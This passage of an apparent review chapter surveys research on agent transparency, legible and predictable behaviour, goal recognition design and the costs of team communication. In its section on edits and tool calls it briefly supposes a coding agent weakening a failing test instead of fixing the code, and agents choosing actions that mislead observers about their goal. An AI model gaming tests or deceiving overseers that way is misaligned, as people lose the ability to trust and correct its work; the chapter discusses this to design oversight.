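The experiments with the clearest performance gains did not measure understanding, and those that found better understanding did not find better performance. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that the early studies had not tested whether transparency improves people's mental models. The argument for transparency depends on the display improving a person's understanding and on that understanding improving the work.

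Research on ships comes closer to testing both. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from a collision-avoidance system. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in this setting, but not workload. It concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision. This research concerns supervising a system, though, which is different from sharing a task with it.

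Trust often goes up when an agent shows more, but this is good only if the agent deserves the trust. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, trust was lowest among people who saw only the reason, although they accepted the fewest wrong recommendations. These participants also found the system less usable than the other two groups did. A designer who chose the most trusted or best-liked version would therefore have chosen one with which people accepted more wrong recommendations. Amitai and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which agents that communicated their intentions gained people's trust without a corresponding improvement in performance.

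Extra information seems to add less to workload than one might expect, since most of these studies found no increase. However, Chen and colleagues mention an experiment by Tove Helldin and colleagues in which information about a classifier's accuracy and uncertainty improved decisions but increased workload and slowed people down. Schadd and colleagues report no significant effect on mental effort in their text but list a significant one in a table.

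People fill in the usual workload questionnaire after the task, so it can miss short periods when they had too much to read. Amitai and colleagues say this may have affected their own results. A low rating can also mean that people had stopped trying to use the information, as some of the Hanabi players did.

Reviews disagree about whether transparency improves performance. One review of 17 experiments found a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents. Rajabiyazdi (2023) contrasts such narrative reviews, which compare findings in words, with a statistical one. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average.

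These conclusions are compatible, because several studies can find a benefit even if the average across all comparable studies is too uncertain to call positive. Reviews of whether people use an agent's advice correctly also tend to be more favourable to transparency. Transparency may well help with some decisions and do little for other kinds of work, in which case an overall average would not be very informative.

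### Why better understanding may not improve performance

In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, conditions were nearly ideal for information to be useful. The information was about the decision people had to make, it arrived before they decided, they had time to read it, and they could choose the other plan. In shared work, an agent's message can fall short on any of these points.

Sometimes people do not need an agent's explanations. Harbers and colleagues note that players could usually work out the agent's reasons from its actions, and that several assumed from the start that it would be cooperative. That assumption was right, so the explanations did not need to correct it. Players might have had more reason to pay attention to the explanations if the agent had been colour-blind or unable to read certain messages.

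The players in the tool-fetching game could also learn what the agent believed by watching it move. It sets off for a station when it is more than 95% sure of it. Each time the player steps away from a station, the agent multiplies that station's probability by 0.05, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If two stations are equally likely and the player steps away from the first, the agent becomes 95.2% sure of the second and heads for it. A display of the agent's beliefs adds little when players can so easily infer them from its next move.

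Information can also come too late. If Anna has already picked up a blue block when the agent announces that it is going for one, the message can only help her decide what to do with her block, because she has already made the trip. None of the experiments described here varied only the timing of a message, so they cannot show how often this happens.

Reading explanations takes attention away from other work. Agents in Blocks World move slowly to give people time to think, but players sometimes still have to enter a room, pick up a block and send a message in quick succession. Harbers and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have saved time in some places and taken up as much in others. If so, the explanations could have a real benefit even though the average showed no difference, and a shorter message would preserve it.

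Having to attend to information about an agent may be a bigger problem for experts than for novices. In 2021, Rohan Paleja and colleagues had people work with a robot in the video game Minecraft and gave some of them information about its behaviour and decisions. Novices benefited from better awareness of the robot, but experts performed worse with the information than without it. The researchers concluded that attending to the information hindered experts more than it helped them. Experts presumably had less to learn from it.

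People may also be unable to act on what they know. Participants who monitored Selkowitz and colleagues' robot could notice that it was about to waste its resources but could do nothing about it. By contrast, people who took part in the language-model agent's work could fix its errors. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans around three constraints, one of which the person knows is unimportant. Showing the constraints helps only if the person can tell the agent to ignore that one.

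Even people who can act may not know how to use the information well. In the software teams on the simulated ship, one version of the agents considered only skill when deciding whether to exchange tasks, while another also considered distance and workload. The version that considered more took longer, 1,596 time units compared with 1,468 on the easy search. Schadd and colleagues suggest that the limits they set for distance and workload were not ideal. Similarly, people who learn that a teammate is busy still have to decide how busy is too busy.

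Researchers could tell these explanations apart in Blocks World by having the agent send the same message, such as "I'm going for the blue block", under different conditions. They could start with a software player that reads every message instantly and uses it well. If that player's team finishes no faster with the messages than without them, the task does not require the information.

If the message helps the software player but not people, the experimenters could send it earlier to see whether timing was the problem. They could also pause the game while people read, which would remove most of the distraction. To find out whether people were unable to act on the message, they could let some players redirect the agent or change their own colour, and hold others to a fixed plan.

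They would also have to track whether the player notices and uses the information in each game. Pausing to ask questions, as Selkowitz and colleagues did, would show whether the player had taken in the message. The game's log would then show whether the player did anything differently, such as leaving a blue block where it was. Both checks are needed to tell whether a player who delivers a second blue block missed the message or knew that the agent had one and delivered another anyway.

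Such an experiment would need many more people than the earlier ones in this game. Suppose a message saves half a minute, and times vary as much as they did in Harbers and colleagues' experiment. If each person plays once with the messages and once without, and the two times vary independently, researchers would need about 180 people for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. They would need fewer if people who are fast in one game tend to be fast in the other, but probably still far more than 16.

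## Choosing actions that reveal what the agent intends

Someone who can watch an agent at work may not need a message to know what it will do. Blocks World for Teams prevents this by hiding the players from one another, but suppose Anna could see the program's figure on her map. It sets off from the drop zone for one of two neighbouring rooms, A or B. The shortest way to A starts along a hall that also leads to B, so for a while she can't tell which room to stay out of. If the program keeps to A's side of the hall from the start, she can tell sooner where it is going, but its walk is longer.

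### Predictable and legible behaviour

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguish two properties that roboticists had often treated as the same. Behaviour is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the behaviour.

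The two properties coincide when only one goal could explain the movement. They conflict when two possible goals are close together, because people expect the direct movement, which fits both goals for much of the way. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting. People write their diaries in their usual hand, with little effort, and write more carefully when someone else has to read their writing.

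The property a teammate needs depends on what they already know. If Anna has asked for the block in room A, she learns nothing new from a detour and may wonder what went wrong. But if the program chose the room itself, the detour could show her which one and save her a wasted trip.

### How an observer infers the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect an agent to be efficient. An observer who sees part of a path can then ask, for each possible goal, how wasteful the path would be if that were the goal:

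P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

P(goal) on the right is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before the agent moved. The extra cost is how much longer the path makes the trip to that goal than the best route. It equals the cost of the path so far, plus the cost of the cheapest route from there to the goal, minus the cost of the cheapest route from the start to the goal. The observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal and rescales the results to add up to 1.

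Suppose Anna thinks rooms A and B are equally likely.

| Path | Extra cost if the goal is A | Extra cost if the goal is B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Detour | 1 | 4 | 0.95 |

For the direct path, the two terms are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135, so the probability of room A is 1 / 1.135 = 0.88. The detour is a slightly odd way to reach A but a very odd way to reach B, so taking it reduces the probability of the wrong room from 12% to 5% for one extra unit of effort.

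The detour matters more if Anna expects the wrong room. If she thought B nine times as likely as A, the probability of A would be 0.45 after the direct path and 0.69 after the detour, so only the detour would make A her best guess. The results also depend on the scale of the costs. If every cost were halved, the probabilities in the table would be 0.73 and 0.82, so someone has to fit the scale to real observers.

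A teammate can do more with an early inference than with a late one. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore score a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal over the trip, with more weight on the beginning:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be, for example, the time left until the agent arrives.

An agent can sometimes make its goal clear without taking extra steps. Suppose a hall has two gates, both four steps ahead, with one two steps to the left and the other two steps to the right. An agent that moves only forwards and sideways needs six steps to reach the left gate, whatever order it takes them in. If it goes straight ahead first, an observer's probability that it is heading for the left gate stays at 0.5 for four steps. If it goes left first, that probability is 0.88 after one step and 0.98 after two. Each route can be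 scored by a weighted average of these probabilities, with weights that fall by one per step from five after the first step to zero after the last. Going straight ahead first scores 0.53, and going left first scores 0.95.

### Rearranging the surroundings

The hall resembles the airport example in *Goal Recognition Design* (2014), in which Keren, Gal and Karpas change the surroundings instead of the agent. Passengers walk from a single entrance to the domestic or the international gates. The *worst-case distinctiveness* of such a place is the largest number of steps someone can take on a shortest route before the route fits only one goal. In the airport it is four, because a passenger can walk four steps ahead before having to turn.

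A single barrier directly in front of the entrance reduces this number to zero, because everybody has to turn left or right at once. It also doesn't lengthen anyone's shortest route. Keren and colleagues make this a requirement, and among the best solutions they look for the one that removes the fewest actions.

The calculation uses two imaginary travellers with different goals who start together. Each step they share counts as slightly shorter than a step taken alone. The difference is too small to make leaving a shortest route worthwhile, so they stay together for as long as their shortest routes allow. The number of steps they take before parting is the worst-case distinctiveness.

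This method works even if the agent makes no effort to be clear, which is why Keren and colleagues also suggest it for detecting intruders. But it assumes that agents take the shortest routes, that actions always have the same effect and that the observer sees everything. The guarantee fails if a passenger stops at a shop first. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) covers agents that take longer routes, by accident or on purpose. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* counts the steps until the observed part of a route reveals the goal, and lowers that number by choosing where to put sensors.

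### Whether people infer goals this way

Dragan and Srinivasa describe an experiment in which 432 people recruited online watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human hand reaching for one of two objects that were close together. Some had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned more points for earlier correct answers. They averaged 6.75 points with the legible movements and 5.73 with the predictable ones, while random guessing would have averaged about 2.5. Others knew the goal and rated how well the movement matched what they had imagined. The predictable, more direct movements matched better for the dot and the human hand, but not for HERB.

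So the two properties can conflict in practice as well as in theory, though the effects were small. The type of movement accounted for about 2% of the variance in each measure.

The result for HERB shows why the model can fail. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One person thought that its large hand would knock over the other object. Another thought that it could move only one joint at a time. The formula depends on what the observer considers efficient, which differed among these people.

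The formula also sets no limit on exaggeration, so with two goals, a path keeps scoring better the further it swings away from the wrong one. To find where exaggeration stops helping, the researchers made seven versions of the dot's path, each allowed to be more inefficient than the last, and collected 297 usable answers. People recognised the goal sooner as the limit on inefficiency rose to 40, but raising it further, up to 320, didn't help. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were less confident with the most exaggerated version than with the version at 40, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

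The model cannot represent that suspicion, because it divides all the probability among the goals on its list. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a path may depart from the expected one. Having many possible goals also leaves less room for exaggeration. If three objects stand in a row, any detour on the way to the middle one suggests one of the others, so the direct path is the most legible.

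### Working with a legible partner

Recognising a goal in a video is easier than acting on it in shared work. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Everyone worked with legible, predictable and *functional* movement. Functional movement reaches the cup without a collision but may twist and turn on the way.

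When the cups were close together, people recognised the right one in 33% less time when the robot moved legibly than when it moved predictably. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, as expected if direct movement is already clear. Functional movement was by far the worst, and one participant said the robot "tricked me". But the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional movements, so the comparison doesn't show how bad such movement usually is.

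People did not complete orders significantly faster with legible movement than with predictable movement (p = 0.27). Some looked back at the robot to check their guess, which used up part of the time they had gained. Still, 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with legible movement, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The test of the averages apparently did not account for each person having tried all three movements, which would make a small gain harder to detect. Legible movement therefore probably saved most people a little time.

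However, the experiment did not measure the delay that legible movements can cause, because the researchers made all the movements last equally long. A robot that moves at a constant speed would arrive later if it took a detour to make its goal clearer.

People also rated the legible movement at least as predictable as the one designed to be predictable. But when 16 other people only watched videos and did not have to infer anything, they chose the predictable movement as the better match for what they expected about 70% of the time. The tea makers seem to have concluded afterwards that they had expected the movement that helped them. Asking people whether an agent was predictable is therefore a poor way to find out whether they could have predicted what it would do.

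They also had a strong reason to watch, because they could not choose their ingredients until they knew the cup. Teammates with other work may look away, and even people who are looking can miss a cue, just as the crew missed the autopilot slowly turning the control wheel in front of them.

*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) removed these human limitations by simulating both partners in software. A leader knew the order in which the team had to collect six items of food, and a follower had to infer the next item from the leader's moves. Neither agent could pick up an item alone. The follower was close to an ideal observer because it saw every move and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

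On the three largest grids, the follower identified the next item about 8 to 17 steps sooner when the leader moved legibly. On smaller grids, the gain was a step or less. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps than the other teams on five of the seven grid sizes and took about as long on the other two.

In a second task, the two agents hunted seven prey that ran away. On a 10 by 10 grid, a legible leader reduced the team's average from 113 steps to 90. On a 15 by 15 grid, the follower still recognised the target sooner with a legible leader, but the team took about 135 steps with either leader. On the largest grid, legibility neither helped the follower recognise the target sooner nor reduced the number of steps. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader who goes straight for a target gives the prey less chance to group together. If so, the legible leader's detours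 on the 15 by 15 grid added about as many steps as better coordination saved.

### Actions that look wrong

Sometimes a person knows an agent's goal and still cannot make sense of its action. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Somebody who asks it to move a block to another place expects it to pick the block up, carry it there and put it down, so tucking in the arm looks like a pointless extra step.

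One solution is *explicable planning*, in which the agent chooses a plan as close as possible to the best one according to the person's understanding of the task. This plan may be less efficient than the one the agent would otherwise choose, or even impossible to carry out. For example, Fetch could fall over if it moved off in the way the person expects.

In *model reconciliation*, the agent keeps its plan and corrects the person's understanding. It looks for the smallest set of facts that would make the person see its plan as the best one. The person in the example does not know that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires crouching, or that tucking in the arm also makes the robot crouch. The first fact alone is enough to explain the plan, but a person told only the second would expect the robot to crouch without tucking in its arm. This is one way to decide which reasons an agent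 should give, which matters when people have little time to read them.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 2018 paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In one study, 27 people played the commander of a search robot in a damaged building. Their map was out of date, and they had to judge whether the robot's route was the best available. They could ask for an explanation, but they lost a few points if they did.

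| Type of plan | Facts in the explanation (average) | Cost of the plan (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | None | 16 |

On average, behaving as the commander expected cost about three times as much as explaining two or three facts, though the comparison is rough because the averages come from different sets of problems. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly.

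People also asked for an explanation of about a third of the explicable plans, even though these were the best routes on the people's own maps. The scoring encouraged caution, and people do not always see at a glance which route is shortest. An agent can therefore choose a much less efficient plan to match what people expect and still have to explain itself.

The robot in this study had an exact copy of the commander's map, but an agent normally must estimate what a person believes. Several explanations may also tie for smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory. However, a successful action can correct a person's map without any message. If the robot drives down a corridor that the map shows as blocked, the commander can conclude that the corridor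 is clear.

### Edits and tool calls

In AI policy, "legibility" can have a broader meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for representing an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate steps in terms that people can understand. This mainly concerns what the agent displays, which is a separate question from whether a software agent can also make its goal clear through its choice of actions.

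The mathematics carries over fairly easily to plans made up of separate actions, as Persiani and Hellström (2026) show in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. For each possible goal, they divide the cost of the lowest-cost plan by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the actions seen so far. The lower this ratio, the less likely the goal. Costs of six and eight, for example, give a ratio of 0.75. In their tests, clearer plans generally had higher costs, and some types of task left little room for clarity. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) instead scores one action at a time, by how much more likely it is under the inferred goal than under the most easily confused alternative. This suits an agent that has to respond to a user it cannot predict.

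The assumptions about the observer carry over less well. Suppose a test fails and a coding agent can either repair the program or weaken the test. Reading the error message and opening both files are consistent with either goal. The walker in the hall could turn first, but the agent has to read the code before it can sensibly edit it.

Extra actions also take software very little effort. When a robot walks away from room B, Anna can rule out B because turning back would waste effort. A coding agent that opens ten irrelevant files loses only a few seconds, so the files it opens are weak evidence of its goal. In the formula, the extra effort is then close to zero for every goal, and the observer is left with the prior.

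Inferring an agent's goal early is also less useful if nobody is watching. If an agent makes six tool calls in ten seconds and its teammate reads the log that afternoon, it hardly matters whether the goal became clear at the second call or the fifth. It matters more that the goal becomes clear before the agent does something hard to undo, and that a person has time to react.

The possible goals are also harder to list. A person who gave the agent its task knows the overall goal and mostly needs to know how the agent is pursuing it, so predictable behaviour may be more useful to them than legible behaviour. A colleague who only sees a file change has to infer the goal, and may not think of the right one. Keeping a repair and an unrelated tidy-up in separate sets of changes would help both of them.

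Mirsky and colleagues include planning with an observer in mind and model reconciliation among the methods that could improve today's agents. They warn that guarantees proved for a particular model may fail when an agent misinterprets language, lacks relevant information or uses a tool with unexpected effects. An agent that can predict what an observer will infer could also choose actions that suggest the wrong goal, and Persiani and Hellström mention planning methods that can either reveal an agent's goal or mislead observers about it. Even honest behaviour is limited evidence of what an agent will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical bounds on how well anyone can make such predictions from past behaviour alone, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent's actions.

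Goal recognition design may be the easiest of these methods to transfer, because people already decide which tools and permissions an agent has. A team could make its test files read-only and require the agent to request access before changing one. The agent could still repair the program without asking, but it would have to reveal a plan to weaken a test before making the edit. Its teammates would not have to watch the rest of its work to find out.

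## How much of an agent's behaviour must be visible

Making the test files read-only makes one of the coding agent's decisions visible but leaves the rest of its work hidden. That is enough if its teammates only have to worry about weakened tests. But a colleague editing the same program also needs to know which files the agent is changing. What people need to see depends on where their work and the agent's affect each other, and a designer can list those places.

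### Listing the dependencies

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for listing what must be visible. Joint activity requires each party to be predictable and directable by the other. The paper adds that each should be *observable*, so that its partners can see the relevant parts of its status and knowledge. It treats legibility as part of predictability. Observability applies to people too, since an agent may need to observe its human partner. Designers should aim for as much of each quality as the team's dependencies require, and no more.

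The designer breaks the job into subtasks and lists what each one requires, such as the ability to recognise an object. They then colour a table to show who can perform each subtask and who can help. For the performer, green means they can do it alone, yellow that they are not fully reliable, orange that they need help, and red that they cannot do it at all. For a possible helper, red means they cannot help, orange that the performer needs them, yellow that they could make the work more reliable, and green that they could make it more efficient. Visibility is needed only where somebody can help.

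One example is a robot, built by Terrence Fong, that cannot always tell whether it can drive through an obstacle. When in doubt, it sends its operator a picture and a yes-or-no question, and if no answer comes in time, it decides for itself. The operator has to see the obstacle, know that the robot will ask before it drives on, and be able to change what it does by answering. The operator does not need to see the rest of the robot's route for this.

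The next table applies the method to Anna and a program that chooses its own colours in Blocks World for Teams. Each row shows what one player needs from the other.

| Subtask | Who can do it | How the partner can help | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a colour | Both | Choose a different one | The partner's colour | Whether the partner will keep to it | Ask the partner to switch |
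| Find a block | Both | Say where one is | What the partner is still looking for | Where the partner will search next | Send the partner to a room |
| Enter a room | Both, one at a time | Stay out of the way | Which room the partner is in or going to | When the partner will leave | Ask the partner to wait |
| Carry the block | Whoever holds it | Not at all | – | – | – |
| Deliver it in order | Both | Replace a lost block | Whether the block is lost | When it should arrive | Ask for a replacement |

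Nothing in the table requires Anna to know why the program prefers the nearest room or which route it takes. But what she needs to know depends on what each player can do. If the program sometimes confused blue with green, Anna would need to know which block it was about to pick up so that she could correct it in rooms she had already visited.

The method identifies information that could help, but it does not estimate how much it would help. According to the table, Anna needs to know which colour the program is going for. Yet in Harbers and colleagues' experiment, telling players the colour before each search did not make their teams faster.

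### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each of 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. Attempts often failed because the robot could not check its own grasp and the script ran without pausing for the operator to check it. The team then made the script run one step at a time and display each action before the robot took it. The operator could now see a grasp going wrong, but could only abort and write a new script. The scripts became dependable once the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

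In the five hose runs of the competition, only half of the 50 scripts ran without the operator stepping in. Eight failed anyway, but the team recovered each time. The team won the competition with 52 points, 13 more than the runner-up. That is encouraging, but it does not show how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in many other ways, including how well their robots walked.

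The team did not try to make everything visible. Signals took at least half a second to reach the robot, too slow for an operator to help it balance, so the team worked on making its walking more reliable instead. The team also kept some controls that operators rarely used. Operators used a simple on-screen tool for 99% of their arm commands, but three of the five runs would have failed without the joint-by-joint controls they used for the other 1%. If the same is true of information, a designer cannot find the minimum that must be visible by deleting whatever people rarely look at.

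### When a message is worth its cost

Another way to decide what to reveal is to compare the value of each message with its cost. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, built this comparison into STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of software agents. An agent sends a message if

chance that the teammate lacks the fact × loss if they lack it > cost of the message

Suppose a duplicated fetch wastes 30 seconds of Anna's time and reading a message takes two seconds. If the message would reliably prevent the duplication, it saves her time on average only when the chance of duplication exceeds 2/30, or about 7%.

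STEAM's agents flew simulated helicopters in military exercises. In good visibility, they did not announce that they had reached a point on the route, because the others had probably noticed and it mattered little if the others had not. They did report enemy tanks, even though the others had probably noticed those too, because missing a tank could be disastrous.

This is a looser version of the duty to inform teammates in Cohen and Levesque's theory. Tambe points out that the theory requires a commitment to reach mutual belief, and that agents can sometimes reach it without sending a message.

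Whether a message saves time also depends on the size of the team. If the program announces its colour to four people, they spend a total of eight seconds reading the message. If only one of them could fetch the same block, the message saves time overall when the chance of that exceeds 27%. If all four are equally likely to do so, the threshold is still about 7% for each. A large team therefore benefits from sending messages only to the people they concern. When everybody announces each fetch to everybody else, the number of messages to read per round rises from two with two players to 56 with eight.

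If time pressure only makes each second more valuable, the threshold stays at 7%, because the time a message takes and the time it could save gain value equally. But a message that interrupts Anna at a bad moment may take ten seconds of her time instead of two, which raises the threshold to 33%. The threshold also rises if the message comes late. Once she has spent 20 of the 30 seconds, only ten are left to save, so even a two-second message needs a 20% chance of duplication to be worth sending.

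The agent's information may also be wrong, and a false message can do harm. STEAM then multiplies the expected gain from a message by the probability that the message is true. It compares the result with the effort of communicating plus the expected nuisance, which is the probability that the message is false times the nuisance a false message would cause. Suppose the program may have lost the blue block. A true report would save 30 seconds, but there is an even chance that Anna would notice the loss anyway. A false report would send her on a needless 15-second trip. With a reading time of two seconds, the program should report the loss only if the probability that the block is lost is at least 57%. If the probability is lower, it can send a weaker message, such as "I may have lost the blue block", which is less useful but also less of a nuisance.

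### How well the rule works

Tambe compared agents that followed the rule with cautious agents that always communicated and reckless ones that communicated very little. The cautious teams sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the teams that followed the rule, and their simulation could no longer run in real time with more than six helicopters. The reckless team got stuck on the way to its destination because none of its agents sent a message the others needed.

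In another exercise, a reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, far fewer than the team that followed the rule sent. But when Tambe made some of the aircraft arrive late, the reckless team failed and the other team did not. Messages can therefore look unnecessary in a test where everything goes to plan.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, compared the rule with the best use of a single message. In their example, an escort helicopter destroys an enemy radar. A transport helicopter that knows this can fly higher and faster; otherwise, it must fly low and slowly. The researchers varied how easily the transport could see that the radar had been destroyed and the penalty for sending a message, from zero to a fixed maximum.

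| Escort's policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always report | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never report | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

The losses are measured against a policy that makes the best possible decision when the escort destroys the radar. On average, always reporting was no better than silence, though this depends on the range of costs tested. STEAM did much better than either, but in a given setting it had to report always or never. The comparison policy also considered how far the transport still had to fly, because a message is worth more at the start of a long, slow flight than near its end.

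A search of all possible policies found one that was slightly better when the transport was likely to see the radar's destruction itself. The escort waited one step, watched how fast the transport was moving, and sent a message only if it was still flying low. An agent that works with people could likewise send a message only when their actions suggest they have missed something. This works only when a short delay in the message does little harm.

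### Where the estimates come from

The rule is only as reliable as its inputs. STEAM's designers entered the costs as low, medium or high. The agents estimated the chance that a teammate lacked a fact partly by assuming that teammates in the same place see the same things. That assumption is risky when the teammates are people. The crew of the aircraft with the fuel leak, for instance, didn't notice the control wheel turning in front of them. An agent that assumes people have noticed everything on a shared display will send too few messages.

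The demand an agent places on people's attention is also hard to measure. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), people pursued a goal while memorising something, and a robot could ask them what the goal was. The questions did not significantly reduce how well people memorised, but people found a robot that asked questions more distracting and less helpful than one that did not. A designer who measured only performance would have concluded that the questions did almost no harm.

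Even an accurate message can make a team perform worse. In *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication* (2023), teams of people and a robot did worse at a fast, shared task when the robot announced its intentions (p = 0.037), mainly when the robot was unskilled. People may have left work to the robot that they could have done better themselves, although the robot did not get significantly more of the shared work when it announced its intentions. STEAM's rule does not account for this effect, because it is based on the assumption that a teammate who learns a fact will act better.

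People also respond differently to different kinds of messages. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that could choose between acting and speaking. When it spoke, it could either tell people what to do or explain its actions. Commands worked best and did not reduce people's trust in the robot, while many participants doubted that its explanations were true. Under the rule, an explanation that people do not believe takes up their attention without preventing any loss.

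Language-model agents face the same choice when deciding whether to ask their user a question. *Value of Information* (2026) describes a method in which the model calculates how much it can expect an answer to improve the result and asks only if this outweighs the user's time and effort. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) proposes interruption budgets. An agent limited to three interruptions a day, for example, has to save its questions for the most important decisions. Someone still has to choose the budget, but a limit of three a day is easier to discuss with a user than how much two seconds of their attention is worth.

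*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces part of the evidence on these burdens to older studies of human-computer interaction. Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey found that people's results depended on when they were interrupted, and Gloria Mark and colleagues measured the burden of recovering from an interruption. The paper also notes that several theories predict that the timing of an agent's questions matters, but that none provides measurements. Teams that want reliable figures will probably have to measure these burdens in their own work.

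People may not want communication with an agent to take as little effort as possible. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 32 participants worked with a robot whose answers varied in how explicit they were and were sometimes incorrect. The participants valued sharing the effort of communication with the robot more than minimising it. A designer who tried to spare them every question could be removing effort they were willing to make.

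### Looking for the minimum

In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) argue that displays based on models such as Chen and colleagues' three levels of transparency demand too much of people who are short of time. Partners in a hurry rely on rules of thumb about each other, so the researchers looked for a small set of information that would be enough for those rules in many tasks. They proposed three kinds of intention: roughly, the agent's overall goal, its next step and the movement it is about to make.

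In a test of this idea, 60 people played a version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and have 50 seconds to deliver as many dishes as they can. Each person played 50 rounds with an agent, and only half of the people saw the agent's intentions.

People who saw the agent's intentions trusted it more (p = 0.028) and thought it contributed more to the team (p = 0.019), but the scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.37). Those who saw the intentions also pressed fewer keys, and in the whole sample, people who pressed more keys tended to score higher. Le Guillou and colleagues suggest that in their kitchen task, people did better by cooking than by trying to coordinate with the agent. As with the unskilled robot, seeing the agent's intentions may have encouraged people to leave it more of the work than its ability justified.

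The experiment did not find the minimum that people need to see, because it showed all three kinds of intention together. To find out which ones people need, researchers would have to test all eight possible combinations, including none and all three. The answer would probably differ between kitchens. In a narrow kitchen, the cooks need to know each other's next movement to avoid blocking the way, while in a wide one, knowing which dish the other is making may be enough.

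Less detailed information can also take up less attention. Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as A Way of Managing Transparency*, give the example of a human pilot and a software navigator who have to visit a growing number of places. When there are few, the navigator can show each one on a map and the order in which it plans to visit them. When new places arrive faster than the pilot can take them in, the navigator switches to a map of where they are densest and gives an exact position only for the next stop.

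The simpler map leaves out details that the pilot may need, such as a place the navigator has forgotten. The switch could also be confusing if it comes without warning at the busiest moment. Scali and Macredie want the agent to announce the switch and people to practise with both kinds of map beforehand. They had not tested this proposal when they made it.

Practice is also useful beyond this example, because someone who has learned an agent's habits needs to hear only about the exceptions. Suppose that in 19 cases out of 20 the program fetches the next unclaimed colour, and Anna knows this. Reading all 20 announcements would take her 40 seconds and prevent one 30-second mistake, while reading only the exception would take two seconds. If learning the habit takes ten minutes of practice, she would recover that time after about 16 games of 20 fetches, so practice makes more sense for a lasting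 team than for strangers. To predict what will surprise Anna, the program also needs information about which habits she has learned.

Teams often decide how much of an agent's behaviour to show before they know what they will need. Some builders of multi-agent systems described this in interviews with Naik and colleagues. One participant described a "catch-22" in which organisations need transparency to trust such a system in the long run, but early adopters first want proof that it works, so transparency is not yet a priority. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency "when things don't go as expected".

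If nobody records what an agent does, it may be too late to find out by the time someone needs to know. One solution is to separate what an agent records from what it displays. A log takes up nobody's attention until somebody opens it, so it can be much more detailed than a display. Developers, users and auditors could all use the same log, each in as much detail as they need. However, logs take up storage and risk exposing private data. They are also little help to a teammate who needs to act now, so they cannot replace the few messages worth a teammate's attention.

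### When interests differ

These calculations assume that everybody wants the same result. Pynadath and Tambe state this assumption and define a team as a group whose members share a goal and have no private ones. With private goals, the effects of more visibility would go beyond the attention it takes. If Anna earned a bonus for every block she delivered herself, she could use the program's announcements to get to the blue block first. The program, if it earned a similar bonus, could announce blue to keep her away from that block.

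Tulli, Correia and colleagues (2019) studied a game of this kind in *Effects of Agents' Transparency on Teamwork*. One person and two agents form a band and try to release five successful albums. From the second round on, each player can improve either their instrument, which helps the band, or their marketing, which increases their own share of the profit. The agents either always helped the band, helped it only after a failed album, or helped it only if the person did (tit for tat). The agents explained their strategy to some participants, with messages such as "My plan is to always improve the instrument", and announced only their next move to others.

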